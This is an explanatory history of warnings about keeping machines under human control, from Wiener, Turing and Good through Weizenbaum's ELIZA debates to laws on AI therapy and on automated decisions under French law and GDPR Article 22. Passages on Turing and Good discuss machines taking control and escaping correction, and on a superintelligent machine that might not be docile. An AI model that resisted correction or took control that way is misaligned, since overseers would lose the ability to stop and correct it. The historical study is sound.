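# Warnings about keeping machines under human control, 1976 to 2026

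## Human control of machines and the warnings before 1976

Human control of machines means that people can decide what an automatic system does, correct it while it runs and stop it. How much control to keep, and over which machines, became a public question in the late 1940s, a few years after engineers built the first electronic computers. From 1976, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a book on decisions that computers should not make, the debate spread to particular uses: official judgments about individuals, aircraft cockpits, nuclear early warning, weapons that pick their own targets and, more recently, AI systems that might surpass the people who build them. Several of the arguments in these later disputes had already appeared in a few short texts from the 1950s and 1960s.

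### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*Automation* means having a machine do a task that a person used to do, by rules or methods set in advance. Cruise control in a car is an example. The driver sets a speed, and the system works the throttle to hold it. *Autonomy* is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A car that chooses when to overtake, changes lane and pulls back in has some autonomy, while cruise control has almost none.

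The *loop* is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Suppose a car detects a gap in the next lane, signals that it could overtake, and waits for the driver to press a button. The driver is *in the loop*, because the car cannot act until a person approves. If the car overtakes by itself while the driver watches the road and can take back the wheel, the driver is *on the loop*. If the car overtakes while everybody in it is asleep, the humans are *out of the loop*.

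In practice, whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends largely on how much time they have to intervene. A driver with half a second to notice that the car is pulling out in front of a lorry has hardly any control, though they may be liable for the crash. If the driver must approve each action but presses the button every time without looking, they are only nominally in the loop.

### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

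The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the problem of time before most of this vocabulary existed. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he worried about its uses from the start. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) quotes a 1948 passage in which Wiener compared the new machines with the atomic bomb. A year later he drafted an article for the *New York Times*, predicting that machines would do what people ask, not what people ought to ask. The editor turned it down, according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old alarms over technology. Wiener gave his full reasoning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May.

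Wiener (1960) opened *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, and that people can therefore interfere with its operation at any time. His counter-example was IBM's checkers-playing machine. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also pauses from time to time to work out from past games which weights would have fitted best with winning, then plays on with those weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame.

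In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener spelled out what such a victory requires. The blogger aelkus lists Wiener's conditions in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*: the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion marks moves as better or worse, and the player can adjust its moves to score higher. Checkers meets all three conditions, but war and business do not, or not obviously, and a designer who wants a machine to learn either one has to invent the criterion.

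A machine can escape human control through speed alone, even if it is no cleverer than its makers. Wiener granted that people might in principle understand any part of a machine's behaviour eventually. But the machine may have finished its task by then, so their criticism comes too late, just as a driver may reach for the brake after the car has hit a wall. Having a switch within reach does not solve the problem, because human action works by feedback, Wiener pointed out, and a person needs information about what is going on to know when to use the switch. He compared the operator with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position.

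Wiener then discussed the purpose people give the machine, using W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" as his example. A sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants wishes, and a friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where the friend's son works comes to tell him that machinery has killed the son, and that the company admits no responsibility but is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his third wish to send it away. The talisman gave him exactly what he asked for. He had not specified that nobody should die for the money, because a person would have understood that without being told.

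Wiener concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot effectively interfere once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The rule applies only when people cannot intervene in time. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that the bottles are unsaleable. The factory is not especially fast, and an owner who checked the warehouse every Friday would not need a perfect statement of his purpose. The rule matters most where the action is quick and irreversible. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help to decide on a nuclear attack. With no real nuclear wars to learn from, they would have to learn from war games, and might then win on points at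 the cost of national survival.

Elsewhere in the article he argued more loosely that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that as machines improved, they would come closer to dominating people. He compared this to a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master, but did not explain how it would happen with machines.

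### How contemporaries answered

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers machine had beaten, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions, he said, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

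Samuel's reply fairly answers Wiener's passage about slaves, which does give the machine something like a will. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about purpose. In Wiener's use of the monkey's paw story, the paw has no intentions of its own, and the disaster follows from the wish. Even if Samuel was right that every intention in the machine comes from the programmer, the programmer could still have specified the wrong thing and found out too late. On learning, the two men were describing the same program and disagreed mainly about whether weights that nobody chose count as something "put in".

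Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on an older Wiener paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani, still judged fears about automation largely unjustified and wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with its dangers. But he conceded that Wiener's calmer view of 1952 had rested partly on a belief that computers would stay severely limited, and that they had since become far more complex than Wiener foresaw. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, grouped the worry with folklore, introducing it to readers of *Fortune* alongside the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

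Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, argued in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* of February 1964 that nobody can stop computer technology, any more than a river on its way to the sea. But people can build dams and control the flow. Wiener, interviewed in the same issue, partly agreed. He said people cannot unlearn how to make computers but can decline to use them in particular situations, just as a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately. He saw the danger in people who leave decisions to a machine out of "laziness or cowardice". On nuclear war, he wanted systems that would tell people when *not* to push the button.

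### Turing, Good and the docile machine

Wiener's main argument applies even to machines of modest ability. Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, had earlier considered machines more capable than people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a radio talk for the BBC, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark Turing made that year, about keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though Turing did not explain how people would recognise those moments.

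I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described a mechanism that earlier warnings lacked. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, dates the mechanism to this report.

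The version that everyone quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

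The fourth step requires two things that the other three do not provide. Each new machine must find the next improvement no harder, relative to its own ability, than the previous machine found the last one, and there must be no ceiling on machine intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) held that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would take many times the expense, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton only a small percentage more. He allowed that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, but thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and three years later called it more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which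 counts against his judgment of the difficulty but not against the four steps.

Good concluded from them that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The safeguard is odd because Good expected the instructions for control to come from the machine, but people could rely on those instructions only if the machine were already docile. He did not say how people would make it docile or check that it was.

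Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He questioned this only in 1998, in an autobiographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant. He suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

### Four reasons for restraint

These texts already give more than one reason for restraining a machine, and later writers added others. It is useful to distinguish four of these reasons because they require different remedies.

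The moral reason is that some decisions belong to people, however good the machine's answer might be, perhaps because the person affected is entitled to a judgment from somebody who can answer for it. Greater accuracy doesn't address this objection, though it does address the objection that machines are unreliable. Good recalled that early computers went wrong very often, and engineers largely fixed the problem. Someone who opposes machine sentencing only because the machine makes mistakes may therefore lose that reason as machines improve.

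Wiener's concern was that a person formally in charge of a machine that nearly always performs well may still lack the time or information to catch its failures. A slower machine or a better display might help, but a second supervisor with the same display might not. Turing and Good feared instead that a machine more capable than its makers may escape correction altogether. Engineering progress, including some of the progress that makes machines more reliable, makes this worry more serious.

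These warnings often appear alongside a different concern, that a person or a block of people may use machines to increase their control over everyone else. Müller quotes Wiener's 1950 warning about this. Human control of the machine doesn't protect against it, since somebody already controls the machine. Aelkus makes a related complaint that the sorcerer's apprentice, another of Wiener's fables, takes the designer's point of view and hardly considers users.

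### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why warnings of any kind tend to come at a bad time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century that took dust from untarred roads to be the motor car's most serious problem.

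The dilemma conflicts with Wiener's rule that people should be sure of the purpose before they start the machine, because on Collingridge's account that is when they know least about the consequences. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct easily after discovering they misjudged them. That advice suits a bottle factory better than a nuclear launch system, and it does little to reassure anyone who expects a machine to resist correction.

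### Telling influence from resemblance

*Documented influence* requires evidence that an old warning shaped a law or military directive, such as a citation in the drafting record or proof that the warning's author helped make the rule. Resemblance alone is not enough, because the reasons for restraint are few and people can arrive at them independently.

Later writers provide examples of both influence from the early texts and likeness to them. Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes and cites Good's definition, so Good's influence is certain. In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong observes a likeness, a "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Pessimists Archive asserts that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" his successors, but offers no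 evidence.

The Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966, six years after Wiener's article. The dates alone do not show that the article influenced the guidelines, because the people who drafted them may not have read it.

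## Joseph Weizenbaum: decisions computers should not make

Wiener and Good worried about machines that might act too fast for their makers or outthink them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to his objections through ELIZA, a program that did neither. He wrote it between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy and designed the first computerised banking system before joining MIT, as Diana ben-Aaron noted in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper.

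### How ELIZA worked

A user typed a sentence in ordinary English and ELIZA printed a reply. The program took its rules from a *script*, a separate file written for one kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk, largely by reflecting their own words back to them. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that a keyword in the user's sentence triggers a *decomposition rule*, which cuts the sentence into parts, and a *reassembly rule* then builds the reply from those parts.

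In the sample conversation from that article, which The Guardian (2023) reprinted, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program dealt with this in four steps:

1. It read from left to right and reached the comma without finding a keyword, so it discarded "Well".
2. It found the keyword "my". It also exchanged the pronouns, turning "my" into "your" and "me" into "you", which left "your boyfriend made you come here".
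3. A decomposition rule for "my" looked for any words, then "your", then any words. This gave an empty first part, "your" as the second, and "boyfriend made you come here" as the third.
4. The reassembly rule called for "your" followed by the third part, and the program printed YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

The procedure requires no information about boyfriends. When the user adds that her boyfriend says she is depressed, another rule matches "depressed" to a short list of unhappy words, and ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. If a sentence contains several keywords, a ranking in the script determines which one the program uses. If it contains none, the program prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user mentioned earlier.

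Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of its subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

### Users, psychiatrists and Colby's proposal

Weizenbaum had opened the 1966 article by predicting that a program like ELIZA loses its magic once somebody explains how it works. According to The Guardian, his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing conversations with ELIZA to study them, users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

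Some psychiatrists saw the program as the beginning of a treatment. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who was writing a similar program, and two colleagues proposed in 1966 that hospitals short of therapists could use such a system. They estimated that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. They said human therapists would remain and become much more efficient, because they would no longer have to see patients one at a time.

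This shocked Weizenbaum more than the secretary's reaction had. She had responded to a machine as if it were a person, but Colby was a professional who knew what happens between a therapist and a patient. If a psychiatrist thought a parody of one interviewing technique captured any of that, Weizenbaum asked, what could he think he was doing with his own patients?

### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

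In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on the book, he regarded deciding as a computation that can ultimately be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgment, which takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. A program can decide whether a prisoner has served the minimum term by subtracting one date from another, but whether to release the prisoner early to see a dying parent is a choice. A prison could write a rule for such cases and program that too, but whoever wrote the rule would have made the choice.

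Weizenbaum thought that judgment comes from having lived as a human being. People learn what grief or loyalty is by having bodies, parents and children, and they never put much of what they learn into words. He described how he and his wife stood over their sleeping children and spoke to each other in silence. A computer would have to learn about the world in some other way, so he thought even a very intelligent one would still not understand certain human affairs.

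Weizenbaum also warned about programs that nobody understands. Many people work on a large program over many years, each patching what others wrote. Eventually the original programmers leave, nobody can state the rules the program follows, and the organisation can no longer do without it. According to Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum worried that managers, physicians and other decision makers then stop feeling responsible for what follows from the program's output. Weizenbaum's most alarming example came from the Vietnam War, when Pentagon computers converted reports of secret bombing in Cambodia into false ones, and senior officials believed the printouts. Because people arranged that deception deliberately, the example is good evidence of how much officials trusted printouts but poor evidence about programs that nobody understands.

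Weizenbaum also denied that a machine's ability to do a task is a reason to let it. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "Nothing". Weizenbaum called it obscene even to ask the question. Engineers can build a program and test whether it is able to sentence people, but in Weizenbaum's view no such test could show that anyone ought to use it.

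Weizenbaum rejected some uses of computers outright. These included projects "whose very contemplation ought to give rise to feelings of disgust", a phrase quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes. Weizenbaum's example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Downes finds him eloquent on the need for moral limits to science but thinks his argument is weaker on the basis for drawing them. Weizenbaum also rejected any use that put a computer in place of what Buchanan quotes as "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which for him ruled out machine psychotherapy and machine judges. He also wanted people to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. Among these, he was suspicious of automatic speech recognition. He thought its military sponsor valued it as a step toward a fully automated battlefield,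 and he expected governments to use it to listen in on conversations.

### The reviews of 1976

McCarthy titled his review "An Unreasonable Book" and called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and that anyone who took him literally would have to give up medicine and experimental biology. In the published review, McCarthy compared the objection to machine therapy with religious objections to dissecting the human body. He wrote that the popes had eventually accepted that a doctor could study the body as a machine and still regard it as the temple of the soul.

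McCarthy discussed the substance in more detail that April, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He disputed the claim that a computer's different experience would keep it from understanding people, arguing that people who are deaf, mute and blind have a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. He recommended no existing psychotherapy program and thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until researchers understood mental processes better. But he wanted to debate whether it was immoral even to attempt to build one, if it underwent the tests for efficacy and side effects that are customary in medicine.

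The word "obscene" troubled him more. He wrote that once people regard a line of research as an obscenity, they begin to ask how to prevent it, and he feared that outsiders were seeking the power to approve or reject scientific work. He asked Weizenbaum to define obscenity and to explain how a student new to the field could be certain of avoiding it. The question was fair, and Weizenbaum does not answer it in his book, since disgust gives no guidance to someone who does not share it.

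Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on programs that advised chemists and doctors, wrote the most careful of the reviews. He reduced the book to the argument that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe, and that it is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. He doubted that anyone could apply the first premise as it stood, because people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote.

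Buchanan also objected on practical grounds that Weizenbaum's guidelines would rule out far too much, because almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have side effects that nobody could foresee. Weizenbaum had asked scientists to listen to an inner voice and find the courage to refuse. Buchanan replied that other people do not know what a scientist's conscience tells him, and are not necessarily safer for knowing that he consulted it. He found it most distressing that Weizenbaum asked, about genetic research, why anybody should have to explain a decision to stop. He argued that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons.

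Buchanan also proposed a remedy. He argued that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it, and that programmers can help by writing programs that display their line of reasoning and let users query their assumptions. He took the general idea from Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.*, which advised giving people and computers the tasks that belong to each. He thought this approach more constructive than giving up the research.

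The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate also at Stanford, accepted more of the case than either of his colleagues. In an e-mail to McCarthy, Lederberg (1976) took Weizenbaum to be prophesying that no machine would ever significantly emulate human imagination, and dismissed this as a matter of personal faith. But he was persuaded by the book's point that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love", which people were unlikely to offer to a machine and ought not to. He added that people should demand the same qualification of the people they trust for ethical leadership.

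Weizenbaum feared that a successful imitation of the mind would make it easier to treat human beings as mere machines. Lederberg disagreed, and thought the experience of Nazi Germany had coloured Weizenbaum's view. He argued that the most savage tyrannies in history, Nazism included, had all believed that human life contains some special vital force, and had claimed more than an equal share of it for one people or creed. He was also less confident than Weizenbaum about which inventions were dangerous. Machines that interpret speech, for example, might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He wanted people to treat each complex program as an experiment and to trust it only after experience had validated it, however clever its designers.

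Lederberg's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* nearly went unread outside the computer networks. According to a note on an archive copy, the New York Times Book Review had solicited and accepted it but, as far as Lederberg knew, never printed it. Stanford then collected the reviews of the book in a memo.

### Weizenbaum's answer

In September 1976, Weizenbaum told Buchanan that his review was deep enough to deserve a carefully written answer, but that he would not find time to write one (Weizenbaum and Buchanan, 1976). He withdrew his comments on Lederberg's review because he believed Lederberg had revised it in response to them. In *Weizenbaum book reviews* (1976), Lederberg remembered changing one sentence.

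In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. He quoted page 210 of his book, where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, and another page where he had called it wrong to argue from present ignorance that something is impossible. He claimed that a computer's intelligence, however great, must always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.

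Weizenbaum used lobotomy as an example in his argument about therapy. Cutting into the frontal lobes "cures" certain mental disorders, he wrote, but one has to ask what harm it does to the patient and to the surgeon. A surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but should still keep some sense of the patient as a whole person. Nobody should force or even encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that a computer therapist would necessarily do so. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. The two men largely agreed about lobotomy but disagreed about machine therapy. McCarthy expected tests to reveal any comparable damage, while Weizenbaum thought the damage was inherent in the method and would extend to a whole culture's idea of what it means to be human. A clinical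 trial could miss that kind of damage, because it compares patients with one another and there is no other culture to compare with the affected one.

### A machine that judges well

If a court tested a sentencing program and found that it sentenced more fairly and consistently than the judges did, by standards the judges accepted, some of Weizenbaum's arguments would no longer hold.

The argument from alien experience is largely unconvincing. Benjamin Kuipers wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) at MIT's AI laboratory after a short seminar with Weizenbaum. He accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from human beings and agreed that this made it unsuitable as a judge or psychiatrist, but he called that a technical judgment rather than a moral one. Technical judgments change with the technology, and Weizenbaum left room for this himself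 when he wrote in the book that people ought not *now* to give computers tasks demanding wisdom, because they had no way yet of making computers wise. In his reply to McCarthy he treats the alienness as permanent, but even a permanently alien machine might sentence people well.

The argument about responsibility holds up better. Even a very good program will sometimes send the wrong person to prison, and that person is entitled to an explanation from somebody who can answer for the mistake. Buchanan's proposal answers part of this objection, if the program can show its reasoning. Kuipers wanted a firm rule that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, at least until somebody works out what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. The rule is sound but incomplete, because it would let a judge sign sentences without being able to follow the reasoning behind them.

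Weizenbaum's remaining claim is that being judged or treated by a machine wrongs a person even when the result is correct. This claim does not depend on any defect in the machine, but it depends partly on how people come to see themselves. ELIZA's users do not fit this easily, because they confided in the program willingly and wanted privacy to do it. Colby, who later sold a program for treating depression, defended it by arguing that a computer does not burn out, look down on patients or make sexual advances to them. Weizenbaum's defenders can reply that a patient who feels respected by a program is mistaken, since nobody is there to respect them. That reply applies to a flawless machine as well as a crude one, but it requires a moral premise about what people owe each other in person. Somebody has to argue for that premise, which Weizenbaum often thought unnecessary. The reply also covers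 less than he wanted, because it applies to the judge and the therapist but hardly at all to speech recognition, where he feared what governments would do with a machine that worked.

### His later work and reputation

Weizenbaum spent much of the rest of his life arguing in public. In 1985 ben-Aaron, writing in MIT's student newspaper, called him "an activist for scientific and educational responsibility". He took part in the debate on missile defence. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group formed in the early 1980s over the military use of computers, gave him its Norbert Wiener Award in 1988. In West Germany he helped to found the Forum of Computer Professionals for Peace and Social Responsibility, known by its German initials, FIfF. He moved back to Berlin in the 1990s and died in 2008. A research institute there that studies the digital society is named after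 him.

Scholars still disagree about Weizenbaum. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) reread the whole book more than forty years after its first German edition and found its argument backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory, much as McCarthy had. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, objected to the habit of treating Weizenbaum as "a lone Jeremiah howling in the wilderness". Weizenbaum's membership of these groups supports Loeb, and so do the reviews of 1976, because even the hostile reviewers knew Wiener's work or shared some of the worry.

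Chatbots have made the book popular again. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* begins with an OpenAI safety executive who reported an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT in voice mode. The executive's experience clearly resembles the secretary's, but ChatGPT can do much that ELIZA could not, and it is no longer too early to ask McCarthy's question of whether such a program helps people.

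### Laws on AI therapy and companions

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions. An AI system may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials.

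The statute makes no exception for a program that performs well in trials, so it is closer to Weizenbaum's position than to McCarthy's. State officials' reasons were less like Weizenbaum's, because they spoke of protecting patients from unregulated and unqualified products and protecting the jobs of qualified therapists. The first reason would weaken if a product were shown to work well, and Weizenbaum never relied on the second.

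China regulates the wider group of services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

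The Illinois act and the Chinese rules resemble Weizenbaum's views, but it is not established whether their drafters ever cited him. The same is true of the French law of 1978, which kept courts from basing judgments of human conduct on automated profiles. The Chinese draft also departs from his views by allowing a machine to act as a companion as long as the user is well and calling for a person only in an emergency.

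## Laws against judging people by machine alone

Weizenbaum objected to machine judges on moral grounds. A dispute over government files had begun in France two years before his book, and ended in a law that limited what courts, officials and companies could decide about people by computer. The European Union later adopted a weaker form of the French rule. Britain has since relaxed the EU rule, and the EU is negotiating whether to do the same.

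### SAFARI and the Tricot report

The French statistics office, INSEE, kept a national register of individuals that gave each person a thirteen-digit number, with most of the digits encoding sex, date of birth and birthplace. In the early 1970s INSEE began moving the register onto a computer under a project called SAFARI, a French acronym for an automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals. If every ministry filed people under the same number, an official could combine a person's tax, health and police records, which separate offices had until then kept under different references.

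On 21 March 1974, *Le Monde* published an article by Philippe Boucher whose headline translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". Boucher reported that the Interior Ministry had a powerful new computer and some 100 million index cards, spread over 400 police files, to transfer to it. Within days, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, barred ministries from linking their files without his permission. In November, the government appointed a commission on computing and liberties. Its 1975 report is named after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot.

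The commission worried more about a slow tightening of social control than about spectacular abuse. It recommended a law and an independent body to oversee the files. The law of 6 January 1978 set up that body, the CNIL, which still supervises data protection in France. The commission reported before *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out, so the book cannot have prompted its work.

### Article 2 of the French law

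SAFARI had raised fears that the state would know too much about people. Article 2 of the 1978 law instead covers judging a person by a computed profile, with one rule for courts and another for everyone else.

No court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on an automated process that defines the person's profile or personality. The wording for administrative and private decisions is nearly identical, but it prohibits only decisions based solely on the profile.

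A French judge deciding on bail may not base the decision even partly on a program's rating of the defendant as likely to reoffend. A housing office may count a similar rating against an applicant if it also relies on something else, such as a record of unpaid rent. Neither rule prevents anyone from looking up facts such as previous convictions, because a list of convictions is not a profile.

French law's rule for courts is unusually strict. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing judge to consider a commercial program's estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. French law would not have let the judge base the sentence on the score at all.

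The rule for offices and companies is much easier to satisfy. An official who receives a profile, glances at the file and signs can claim that the decision had a second basis. Article 3 of the law gave people some means of testing such a claim by entitling them to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

### From the French law to the GDPR

The French rule for offices and companies entered European law through a data protection directive that the European Commission proposed in 1990. Under the proposal, nobody would be subject to an administrative or private decision resting solely on "automatic processing of personal data defining his profile or personality", which repeats the French rule almost word for word. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave traced the provision back to the French rule in *Minding the Machine* (2001). European law did not adopt the stricter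 French rule for courts.

When the Commission revised the proposal in 1992, it explained that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about managers and physicians. The rule does not obviously address this problem, because it covers decisions that rest solely on a computer, and a person who gives the computer's answer too much weight is still taking part in the decision.

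Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It allowed such decisions in connection with a contract, or where a law authorised them, subject to safeguards. Companies could avoid the article fairly easily. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score is not an automated decision if a person makes the final decision based on it.

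The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one reached with no real human involvement. It applies when three things are true:

1. Somebody takes a decision about the person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which may include profiling.
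3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An advertisement chosen by an algorithm would rarely have a large enough effect to qualify.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion.

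The GDPR is looser than the French law of 1978 in two respects. It allows exceptions for consent and contracts, which the French ban did not, and it restricts courts, like everybody else, only when their decisions are solely automated. (Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive of 2016, which also restricts only solely automated decisions.) The GDPR is broader in another respect, because Article 22 can cover a decision that involves no assessment of behaviour or personality.

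When France adapted its law to the GDPR in 2018, it kept its special rule for courts but used the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law to let officials fully automate more administrative decisions. The Constitutional Council accepted this on several conditions, including that no authority may rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of whoever is responsible for it.

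Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result, and a token gesture is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role in most of the decisions before it was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), published by a marketing trade site, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

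### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and shops. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

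If that was right, Article 22 left a gap. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but said it made no decision. The bank made the decision, but a bank employee might have been involved, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. OQ could then get an explanation from neither.

The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on 7 December 2023. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automatic. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that, in practice, a bank refuses the loan in almost every case where the score is too low.

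The judges concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody invokes it. A German provision on scoring might have served as legal authorisation, but the judges seriously doubted that it met EU requirements and left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

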